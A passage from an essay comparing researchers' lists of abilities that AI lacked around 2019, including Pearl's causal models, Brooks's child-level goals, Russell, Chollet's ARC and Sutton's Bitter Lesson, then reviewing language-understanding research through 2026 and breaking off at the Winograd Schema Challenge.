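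A made-up example shows how a causal model helps. Suppose that half the patients with some disease have a severe case, and that doctors give a drug to 90 percent of the severe cases but only 10 percent of the mild ones. With the drug, 50 percent of severe cases and 90 percent of mild cases recover. Without it, the figures are 40 and 80 percent. The drug helps both groups. But overall, only 54 percent of those who take it recover, compared with 76 percent of those who don't, because most of the people taking it have severe cases.

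Pearl's formula for this situation is P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z), where z is the severity. It averages the recovery rates at the different levels of severity, weighting each by how common that level is among all patients. This correctly gives a recovery rate of 70 percent if everyone takes the drug and 60 percent if nobody does.

The formula is right only if severity affects who gets the drug. If z were a side effect of the drug, the same calculation on the same numbers would generally give a wrong answer. Choosing the right calculation therefore requires knowing what causes what. Pearl pointed out that in a three-variable case like this one the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumed causal diagram, so that knowledge must come from elsewhere, such as an experiment or an understanding of how doctors prescribe.

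Pearl described seven tasks that he thought were beyond the machine learning of the time and that causal models had made possible:

- stating causal assumptions so that people can inspect and test them
- correcting for hidden common causes
- answering counterfactual questions
- separating direct from indirect effects
- applying what one has learned in changed conditions
- dealing with missing data
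- finding out which causal models are compatible with the data

He classed deep learning as association, together with ordinary curve-fitting, however impressive its results. To explain why prediction wasn't enough, he compared Babylonian and Greek astronomers. The Babylonians made much better predictions, but the Greeks, with their fanciful models of the heavens, were the ones who thought of measuring the size of the Earth.

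Pearl concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". He wrote "solely" where he still saw a role for deep learning. He wanted to combine data with causal models, and thought deep learning was very good at estimating quantities once a model had identified them. His conclusion is also limited to "model-blind" systems. His mathematics shows that a system can't work out the effects of actions from passive observation alone, but a system that acts, or that reads what people have written about their experiments, has more than passive observations to learn from. Pearl himself noted that children learn about interventions by playing with things.

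### The abilities of small children

In a four-part essay from July 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had taught at MIT, started from two jobs he wanted AI to do. He imagined one system that looks after an elderly person at home and another that plans a hospital's dialysis ward. The third part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, describes seven things that AI could hardly do. Brooks said he could have chosen many others, and that the list became more speculative towards the end.

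The first is real perception. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign had made a car's vision system mistake it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People find this absurd because stop signs are red. But the light reaching the eye from a red object varies with the illumination, and people see a constant colour only because their brains correct for this. Brooks did not think a network would learn such a correction from labelled photographs, and he estimated that human perception relies on about a hundred such tricks.

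The next item is manipulation. The robot hand Brooks's company sold in 2017 had the same basic design as one he had programmed in 1977, with two parallel fingers that slide together and apart. He thought a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber was more dexterous than any robot hand ever built, which suggests that better hands alone would not solve the problem.

Reading a book is hard because writers leave out what they expect readers to know, as Lenat's team had found when they worked through encyclopedia articles. Brooks thought people diagnose and repair things around the house by running a rough simulation of the world in their heads, and no AI system had a general ability to do this. Relating behaviour to maps requires something similar, since the hospital planner would have to imagine how patients and staff would move around a ward that doesn't exist yet. Brooks considered this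 the closest of the seven to being solved, because video games already did part of it.

The sixth is writing or debugging a computer program. Brooks removed all the meaningful names from a tiny function and sent it to two colleagues, one of whom worked out that it reversed a list. He believed AI was about as far from doing this as it could be. Three years later, language models were writing short functions from descriptions.

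The last is bonding with humans. Brooks was more encouraged about this one because of Kismet, a robot head his student Cynthia Breazeal had built in the 1990s. It could hold people's attention with eye contact and simple facial expressions. One visitor had a fairly coherent conversation with it, although it neither understood nor spoke English.

Brooks distrusted good test results as evidence of progress on any of this. A program had beaten MIT students at first-year calculus in 1961, and it could do nothing else that one would expect of an MIT student. In the final part, Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, he therefore set four goals in terms of what children can do:

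- The object recognition of a two-year-old, who can tell that an oddly shaped chair is a chair, and who needs to see only one picture or toy giraffe to recognise giraffes from then on.
- The language understanding of a four-year-old, who can follow a conversation among several people and knows who is talking to whom.
- The manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks and safely pick up a cat.
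- The social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that someone who didn't see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place.

He set no tests for these goals because he expected people to find ways to game them. He wanted well-informed people to judge after spending a long time with the system. That makes the goals harder to game, but it also lets people disagree indefinitely about whether a system has reached them.

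As a remedy, he wanted systems with an ongoing existence that could look after themselves, and he recalled a remark that Lee Sedol was supported by a cup of coffee and AlphaGo by 200 engineers. He also wanted some important abilities built in, which he thought would be quicker than having a system learn everything. He asked enthusiasts for learning whether they would want the tax authorities to replace their spreadsheets with a network trained on millions of example spreadsheets. He reprinted ten candidates for building in from another paper by Marcus, among them representations of objects, causality, and the ability to weigh costs and benefits. He left open whether machines had to do things the way humans do, and he wrote that even reaching all four goals would be only a small part of the way to human-level intelligence.

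### Russell and Chollet in 2019

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. According to Rohin Shah's summary, the book's examples of missing breakthroughs are understanding language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing mental activity. In an interview with getAbstract, Russell did not mention common sense, and he spoke of reasoning and planning over long time scales instead of discovering hierarchy.

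These are two descriptions of the same problem, as Russell's explanation in the interview makes clear. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor control decisions, and nobody can plan those one by one. People think at many levels instead, from small movements of the steering wheel to driving to work to having a career. A machine that could discover such levels for itself could plan much further ahead. Russell considered this the most important item on the list.

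He thought the breakthroughs were necessary but did not know whether they would be sufficient or how long they would take, and he warned that they could come overnight. He told Aventine in an interview that "the faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer", and that new algorithms had allowed researchers to use the available computing power. He mentioned probabilistic programming, perhaps combined with deep learning, as a possible next wave. Probabilistic programming provides a general way to represent uncertain knowledge and to reason and learn with it.

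A month after Russell's book, Chollet proposed a way to measure what he thought was missing. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, a system that needs 100 million games to master Go may be very skilled without being very intelligent. He also published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as simple ideas about objects, numbers, geometry and goals.

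People could solve ARC without practice, and Chollet knew of no machine learning method that could make meaningful progress on it. He still proposed program synthesis as the remedy, now with programs made of basic operations on objects and shapes. He thought a program that solved ARC at human level would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this claim "highly speculative" and recalled that researchers had once had similar hopes for chess. He also saw a risk that somebody would find a shortcut that solved the puzzles without intelligence, and he planned to hold public competitions to find out whether one existed.

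## The lists compared at the end of 2019

The table compares six lists available by the end of 2019: McCarthy's 1996 paper, the six ingredients of Lake and colleagues, Marcus's ten limits, Pearl's case for causal models, Brooks's seven hard things together with his four goals, and the four breakthroughs Russell named in the interview with getAbstract. "Yes" means at least one entry is mainly about the ability, and "in part" means the author brings it up under another entry.

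| Ability | McCarthy | Lake and colleagues | Marcus | Pearl | Brooks | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Common sense | yes | yes | in part | no | in part | in part |
| Learning from few examples | no | yes | yes | in part | in part | in part |
| Causal reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes | in part | no |
| Managing one's own thinking | yes | in part | no | no | no | yes |
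| Long-range planning | in part | in part | in part | no | no | yes |
| Cumulative learning | in part | yes | yes | in part | no | yes |
| Social understanding | no | yes | in part | no | yes | no |
| Perception | no | in part | in part | no | yes | no |
| Dexterity | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

No ability is on all six lists. Causal reasoning comes closest, with its own entry on four and a mention on a fifth. Common sense, learning from few examples and cumulative learning also come up on five lists each, but often under another heading. Long-range planning, which Russell considered the most important item, has its own entry only on his list. Marcus, for instance, remarked that networks' trouble with hierarchy would probably affect planning and motor control too.

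Some cells in the table could reasonably be different. Brooks is marked "in part" for causal reasoning only because he reprinted Marcus's candidates for what to build in, which included causality. Russell is marked "in part" for common sense only because Rohin Shah's summary of his book mentions common sense.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, made a similar comparison in 2019. Its *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* sorts published arguments by the ability they concern. Lake's group, Marcus and Pearl support causal models in that list too. The compilers included any work that plausibly supported pessimism about current methods, even if its author was not a pessimist.

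### What the agreement is worth

The six had been reading one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately. Marcus cited Lake's group on how little data people need, Pearl on causality, and a review of common sense he had written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He also thanked Chollet for comments on the draft. Lake and colleagues cited Marcus's earlier work on neural networks. Brooks cited McCarthy's 1958 paper and quoted the abstract of Davis and Marcus's review. He explained that the title of his essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, was taken as a tribute from a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, which listed the main research areas as search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

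Readers can therefore easily count one argument twice. AI Impacts gives two references for the claim that machines lack common sense, one to Davis and Marcus and one to a passage by Brooks about reading books. But in that passage Brooks quotes Davis and Marcus, including their question of whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Marcus used the same question in his own list. Brooks himself added that common sense lets people narrow what is possible to what is plausible, and then to what is probable.

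The authors also drew on the same few systems. Marcus and Brooks both mentioned the vision system that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and Lake's group and Marcus both discussed DeepMind's Atari player. The failures were real, so the lists are good evidence of what AI lacked at the time. They are weaker evidence that fixing these failures would take new ideas, since several people looking at the same generation of networks could easily make the same mistake about the next one.

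The agreement on causal reasoning counts for more than the other agreements because the researchers came to it from different fields. McCarthy was trying to describe the effects of actions in logic, Lake's group was studying how people learn, and Pearl had worked out mathematically what can't be inferred from observations. Still, they didn't all want the same thing. A program that recognises a handwritten letter by working out the pen strokes has the sort of causal model Lake's group asked for, but it can't work out whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

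The entries for common sense share little more than the name. McCarthy meant a large body of facts about the world, which he wanted to write down as axioms, and ways of reasoning from them. The closest thing on the list of Lake and colleagues is what they called "start-up software", the intuitive physics and psychology of very young children. Brooks meant the background knowledge that writers expect of their readers. In one of his examples, a telephone and an electrician can both be "working", but German uses a different verb for each, so a translator has to know what telephones and electricians do. A baby has some of the common sense that Lake and colleagues described, but almost none of the kind Brooks meant. Anyone testing a machine for common sense has to decide which kind to test.

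### Where the authors differed

McCarthy wrote that researchers could reach human-level AI either by finding out how the human mind works and simulating it, or by studying the problems the world poses and writing programs to solve them. He thought both routes would eventually succeed and described them as "more a race" than a choice. He took the second route, and Lake's group took the first. In a footnote, Lake and colleagues quoted a well-known argument against their approach from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, that people learned to fly only once they stopped imitating birds.

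This is one reason some entries are abilities and others are mechanisms. Someone who studies people will tend to list the parts they find in people, such as intuitive physics. McCarthy also listed mechanisms, including nonmonotonic reasoning and contexts as objects, because he had a particular kind of program in mind. Russell's four items and Brooks's four goals are abilities, which a machine could have however it worked inside. That makes them easier to check, but a list of mechanisms gives researchers more guidance on what to build.

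The authors also disagreed about how much structure to build into machines. Marcus and Brooks wanted some from the start, and Marcus complained that deep learning researchers had a strong bias against using prior knowledge. Pearl wrote that learning machines need "the guidance of a model of reality". Lake's group left the question open.

Brooks, a roboticist, wanted programs that could look after themselves "whether they are embodied or not". Of the two systems he imagined, the carer for an elderly person would need hands, but the hospital planner could do its job without them. He mentioned that warehouse robots could already bring the right shelf to a packing station, but a person still had to move the item from the shelf to a box, even though companies could save money by automating this.

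Whether dexterity belongs on a list depends on the definition of human-level AI. AI Impacts uses a definition from a 2016 survey, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks such as packing boxes. If human-level AI only has to do intellectual tasks, as Russell's four items suggest, a machine could reach it without dexterity. Perception is harder to leave out, because many intellectual tasks involve looking at something.

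### Sutton's objection

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers kept making the same mistake. They built their own understanding of a problem into a program. This usually helped at first, but then progress slowed, and eventually somebody overtook them with a more general method that used far more computation.

He gave four examples:

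- In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, this time with the help of learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
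- In computer vision, researchers once told programs to look for edges or cylinders, and neural networks that learn what to look for now do much better.

Sutton's explanation was that computation keeps getting cheaper, but not by much during a typical research project. A researcher who wants results soon will therefore treat the available computation as fixed, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. He concluded that people should stop giving programs built-in ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself. The two methods he knew of that could use almost unlimited computation were search and learning.

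Sutton's argument is a good one against many of the remedies in the lists. For example, the things Marcus suggested building in include representations of objects, locations and paths. McCarthy proposed that Go programs divide the board into smaller positions, as people do, which is an example of what Sutton described.

But it weakens the lists of abilities much less. If a machine learned to plan over many years without anybody programming in the levels of abstraction, both Sutton and Russell could be satisfied. Sutton also didn't say that the learning methods of 2019 were good enough. Someone may still have to invent a better general method, which would also be a breakthrough. In all four of his examples, it is fairly easy to tell whether a program has succeeded, which is not true of common sense or social understanding.

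Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which starts with convolution, a design in which a network applies the same filter to every part of an image, so it does not have to learn separately to recognize a cat on the left and a cat on the right. Human designers built this in, and Brooks thought that making networks learn it would increase the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the few built-in notions that modern vision systems still used.

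Brooks also argued that people had only moved their work to choosing the structure of each network, planning the training, and putting their knowledge into the labels on the training data. He called it "sleight of hand" to claim that such systems succeeded without human knowledge. Most of his remaining objections were about the money, computing power and energy these systems needed. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks, Moore's law was slowing, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

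The point about labels was fair for image recognition at the time, but it applies less well to language models, which learn from unlabelled text. The point about network design still holds, since people had to invent the transformer. The costs show that Sutton's approach is expensive, but a company that can pay them may still get the result.

Brooks reported that many newcomers to AI agreed with Sutton, but that designing structure for a task had been much more fashionable at a workshop on deep learning at the National Academy of Sciences that month.

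### A sympathetic reader of the critics

In *Deep learning - deeper flaws?* (March 2018), the AI researcher Richard Ngo summarised four critiques of deep learning, including those of Marcus and Pearl. He was fairly confident that the next breakthroughs in AI would come from some kind of neural network, but thought that several of the objections were "quite a long way from being overcome".

In another of the critiques, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow commands such as "jump around left twice" in a tiny artificial language. The best network scored 99.9 percent on new commands that resembled the training examples, but 20.8 percent when the new commands were longer than any it had trained on. Networks that had seen "jump" only on its own almost never managed "turn right and jump". Ngo had found something similar in a project of his own, where his networks learned to recognise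 rotated digits and digits with inverted colours, but not digits that were both.

Ngo thought that more engineering and computation might solve some of the problems on Marcus's list without new insight, but that others were more fundamental. Marcus's example network could not copy odd numbers. Adding odd numbers to the training data would fix that, but a realistic problem may have far too many gaps of this kind to fill one at a time. A reader replied that human-level AI might take a few more insights, but that making neural networks even bigger could plausibly be enough.

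The fourth critique, by Alex Irpan, was about reinforcement learning. An improved version of DeepMind's Atari player needed about 83 hours of play to reach human level at a game, while a person needs a minute or two. Even successful methods failed in 20 or 30 percent of runs only because the random starting point was different. Ngo accepted that reinforcement learning had very few successes in the real world, but predicted that people would overestimate its effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. That was a good prediction, given what reinforcement learning later did for programming.

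### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys from this period reveal little about why experts disagreed. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answer was a 50 percent chance within 45 years, but some were confident it would happen within a decade, and others gave it only a 10 percent chance by the end of the century. These forecasts don't show what any of the researchers thought was missing.

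Carla Zoe Cremer therefore interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 for *Deep limitations?* (2021), asking for reasons why deep learning might not reach human-level performance on cognitive tests. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. She chose them for the variety of their arguments, so the study doesn't measure how common each view was.

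Between them, they named 40 limitations. Cremer warned that some of these overlap and that different names may refer to the same problem, as with the published lists. All of the experts considered deep learning useful. She found five questions on which optimists and pessimists looked at the same issue and drew opposite conclusions:

- Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Is their ability to generalise a reason for optimism?
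- Are causal models that explain the world necessary, and can deep learning build them?
- Will long-range planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Does a system have to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

Causal models and planning are in both this list and the earlier ones. Language is not one of the five questions, although Marcus, Brooks and Russell had all listed it.

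The optimists thought that researchers could overcome the limitations of networks within deep learning, or that some of the missing abilities were not essential to intelligence. They thought reasoning and planning might appear as networks got bigger, and some found it plausible that researchers already had all the fundamental insights. The pessimists expected to need new algorithms because they thought deep learning required disproportionately more data for each new feature. One of them compared the belief in continued progress to a religion.

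The experts disagreed mainly about whether closing the gaps would take a new idea, and in early 2020 neither side could settle the question. One optimist suggested that incremental work, such as training networks on code from the code-sharing website GitHub, could lead all the way to superintelligence. The models that OpenAI trained on public code in 2021 did more than most of the critics had expected from that method, but were far from superintelligent.

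## Language understanding, 2018 to 2026

Marcus, Brooks and Russell each listed a different problem in language understanding. Marcus thought neural networks had no good way to represent clauses inside other clauses. Brooks wanted machines that could read a book, filling in what the writer leaves out, and follow a conversation as well as a four-year-old. Russell wanted real rather than superficial understanding, which is the hardest of these to test.

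Brooks also quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had found passages that Google Translate mistranslated because their meaning depended on several sentences of context. Hofstadter wrote that he imagines a scene before looking for words to translate it, whereas Google's program worked by "bypassing or circumventing the act of understanding language". Critics later said much the same about language models.

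### New combinations of familiar words

Sentence structure is the easiest of these to test. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of known parts compositional generalisation. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested neural networks for it with SCAN, the artificial language that Richard Ngo discussed. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and the network has to turn each one into the right sequence of actions:

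- "Jump thrice" means jump, jump, jump.
- "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice, then jump.
- "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over.
- "Jump thrice after walk" means walk first, then jump three times.

They used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They tried 180 versions and tested them on commands they had left out of the training data. These were the best scores in the published version:

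| Commands left out of training | Best score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that take 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because the networks had seen left turns in many combinations, such as "walk left", but had seen the jump action only as the answer to "jump". Even with "turn left", one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right and "jump right and turn left" wrong, a mistake that is hard to imagine from a person who understood the words. When Lake and Baroni added 32 combinations with "jump" to the training data, the score on the other combinations rose to 88.4 percent. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many examples to learn what a person can work out without any.

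The training commands for the length test took at most 22 actions. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early, but even when the researchers told the best one how many actions to produce, it got only 60.2 percent right. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) gives another reason. About 80 percent of the test commands contain a pattern such as "jump around left thrice", which takes 24 actions by itself and so never occurred in training. So the test measures more than length, but a person who knows "jump around left" and "thrice" would still have no trouble with it.

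Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks weren't extracting rules, such as "to do something twice, do it and then do it again". They thought this might help explain why neural networks needed so much data.

### What solved SCAN

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) showed that a version of GPT-3 could solve SCAN's long commands without further training. When the researchers put some examples in the prompt and asked for the actions directly, the model got 16.7 percent right. They then had it break each command into shorter ones, such as "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk" for "look opposite right thrice after walk". The model translated these in order, using earlier answers to work out later ones, and got 99.7 percent right. An older version got only 60.7 percent with the same method.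 Having the model write out its reasoning without first dividing the command did not help. But the researchers had shown the model how to divide commands, and working that out is much of what SCAN was supposed to test.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, instead trained a small transformer to get better at recombining words in general. They gave it 100,000 tasks, each with its own made-up language, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. In each task, the network saw a few examples and had to interpret new phrases. In a language it had not trained on, it answered correctly 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for 25 people. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni had also trained it to make the mistakes people typically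 make. On SCAN, a similar method cut the error rate for "jump" from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent, but the network still got all the long commands wrong.

Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A program that stores the sentence as a relation between two names can swap the names, but nothing about a neural network guarantees that it can. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested Lake and Baroni's network on 100 randomly generated phrases, varying which word went with which colour. The network got 51 right every time and 25 wrong every time. It had been trained only on operations that produce two to eight circles, and it could not learn one that repeats a circle nine times, or even one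 that leaves a circle unchanged.

Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even perfect answers would not have met the challenge, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all human minds have this ability. That question matters for cognitive science, but researchers could build a human-level machine without answering it. The network's trouble with nine circles is more relevant to AI, because it means the network had learned the skill only within the limits of its training.

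The original length test is still hard for larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SCAN's shorter commands. The models got between 12 and 23 percent of the longer ones right, about the same as the best recurrent network of 2017. Reinforcement learning improved the scores by only 3 to 12 percentage points. This suggests that GPT-3 succeeded in 2022 mainly because it broke the commands into parts, and less because of its size.

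Larger networks do better on some tests of this kind. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) trained small transformers to find the moves that turn one grid of digits into another. On problems where the moves partly cancel each other out, a network with 1 million parameters solved 16 percent and one with 88 million solved 55 percent. The larger network still did worse on these problems than on ordinary ones, of which it solved 80 percent.

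Such tests are harder to run on commercial language models, because a model may already have seen the "new" combinations in its training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) point this out in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. They therefore showed models all the data and asked for a program that explained it. Four letters determined the symbols in a four-by-four grid. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 out of 100 for finding the rule when each letter controlled one row, but none of the eleven models scored above 10 when each letter controlled four scattered cells. In the second case, o3-mini's programs mostly listed the sixteen cases. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

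### How predicting words can teach grammar and meaning

Marcus complained that a language model receives a sentence as a string. Its training also includes no explicit grammar rules, but it might still learn structure by predicting, one word at a time, sentences such as "The keys to the old cabinet were missing, so Anna had to break the lock."

After "cabinet", the next word could be "was" or "were". The nearest noun is singular, so a model that looked only at neighbouring words would tend to choose "was", which is wrong because the verb must agree with "keys", five words earlier. Each such mistake adds to the error that training reduces. Memorising sentences would not help much, because most sentences occur only once. Keeping track of the subject while passing over the phrase that describes it helps across millions of different sentences, and this is a piece of hierarchical structure.

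Predicting the last word takes more than grammar. Common continuations of "break the" include "law", "ice" and "news". To give "lock" a high probability, the model has to use the facts that keys open locks, that cabinets can have locks, and that someone without a key may resort to force. The word "so" also matters because it signals a consequence. A model that represents these connections will predict better than one that doesn't.

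This explains why training could produce such representations, but a model might also rely on shortcuts, so researchers have to examine its internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model's internal patterns for smallness and for the idea of an opposite were largely the same in all three languages, while other patterns determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "opposite" with one for "synonym", the model gave a word like "little" instead, which shows that the patterns helped produce the answer. However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

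*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how well a network's representations preserve the way a phrase is built from its parts. It finds that this measure predicts how well the network handles new combinations, which is the ability that SCAN tests.

Models still don't generalise quite as people do. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who had encountered a new verb only in active sentences extended it to passive ones, even without explicit evidence of its meaning. The language models behaved very differently. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that models use a new word sensibly only once they represent it as similar to words with related meanings.

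### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as the marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. For example, someone who says "open the window" wants a particular window open. A system trained only on text is given the form but not the intent, so they argued that it has no way to learn the relation between them.

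In their best-known example, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can praise the idea, although it could not build one. Then a bear attacks the speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

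This has held up badly as a prediction about language models, since current models give sensible advice about bears. The octopus overheard only two people, while the models were trained on what thousands of people wrote about bears. But defending the prediction on those grounds means accepting that enough text can make up for a lack of experience, at least on subjects people have written about.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill questioned the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argued that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts. Knowing what "uncle" means, for example, is largely a matter of knowing how uncles are related to parents, brothers and nephews, and a model can learn that from text. William Merrill and colleagues reported some evidence for this in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people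 and large language models* (2024). They found that models can learn aspects of entailment (which statements follow from which) just from the words that occur together. Words with similar meanings occur in similar places, so a model has to learn something about them to predict where they go, but Merrill and colleagues left open whether this amounts to understanding.

Another reply is that the argument no longer applies to the systems people use. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn some meaning if its data included something besides form. Their example was a system trained on Java programs without being shown what they do, and they accepted that tests showing the correct outputs would help. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and reward them for writing programs that pass tests.

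Bender and Koller argue that a system understands a sentence if it can get from the words to what the speaker meant, and that fluent replies don't prove it can. Piantadosi and Hill think it is enough for the system's concepts to stand in the right relations to one another, which researchers can investigate by examining its inferences and internal representations. Better test scores alone will not settle this disagreement, but they do matter for human-level AI, which only requires a machine to do what people can do with language.

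### Books, translation and conversation in 2026

In 2024, Google tried something close to Brooks's idea of learning from a book. It gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and some example sentences. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Seth Aycock and colleagues found, in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), that the models they tested got almost all the benefit from the book's example translations and little from its explanations of the grammar, the part most like ordinary reading.

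Models also get worse as the prompt gets longer, even when they could handle each part separately. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, keep the document outside the prompt. The model writes a program that divides up the text, calls a language model on the pieces, and combines the answers. After reinforcement learning on short texts only, this system could handle texts 2 to 64 times as long, and it improved more on them than a model that took in everything at once. In one test, the texts were 2 to 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) long, longer than almost any book. This is similar to what Zhou's team did with SCAN in 2022, except that the model now learned for itself how to divide the work.

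Hofstadter's complaint about context applies less to language models than to the translation programs of 2018, because a language model can use a whole document when translating a sentence. Languages with little written material are a harder test. In linguistics olympiads, school students get sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the grammar, and translate new sentences. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 completely solved 19 such puzzles, but only four of them came from the two hardest levels, and most involved well-known languages.

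In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, and members of its jury graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal, and would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. The five languages in the problems were all rare, and removing their names and background information lowered the model's automatically graded score only slightly.

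The jury still saw differences between the models' solutions and good human ones. People tended to find one compact analysis that covered all the data, while the models reasoned from one question to the next and sometimes contradicted themselves. The organisers had asked for a separate explanation of each answer, which may have encouraged this. No model identified a short vowel that marks the more distant past in Komnzo verbs, although some contestants did. Translating into Komnzo was also hard, even for models that could translate out of it.

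In conversation, models can pass for people, at least for a few minutes. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants exchange messages with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was which. Participants took GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a certain personality, for the human 73 percent of the time. These chats did not test whether a model can follow a conversation among several people, as Brooks's four-year-old can. Models have had trouble with what speakers leave unsaid. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which they preferred literal readings, missed implied meanings, and settled on one interpretation of an ambiguous sentence. A model that reads too literally and misses what is implied might take "it's cold in here" as a remark about the temperature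 when the speaker wants someone to close the window.

Language best fits the verdict "tests passed, ability disputed". Most of the progress in everyday reading and writing came from scaling, without the built-in symbolic representations that Marcus recommended. Handling long commands and long documents also required having a model divide a problem into parts, which is useful but hardly the conceptual breakthrough Russell expected. Researchers still disagree about whether the result is the real understanding he asked for. Besides the octopus thought experiment, doubters can cite cases where models miss what people imply or learn little from a grammar's explanations.

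## Common sense, 2012 to 2026

Common sense meant at least three things in these lists. One was knowledge of everyday facts, such as that a father is taller than his baby son. Another was intuitive physics, a feel for how objects fit, fall and break. A third was knowing which facts matter for the problem at hand, the part Bar-Hillel thought no program would manage.

In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus asked whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, a question Brooks later quoted. They also asked whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. The carrot question is about physics. Nobody learns a rule about pins and carrots, so the answer must come from a more general rule, and it is hard to say how general. The rule should also cover nails in wood and staples in paper, but not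 a pin in water, where the hole fills immediately. The salad question depends on a fact about polyester, but it is also about relevance, since a cook who has run out of lettuce doesn't even think of using a shirt.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

For some years, the main test of common sense was about pronouns. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), proposed using pairs of sentences like this one:

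- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

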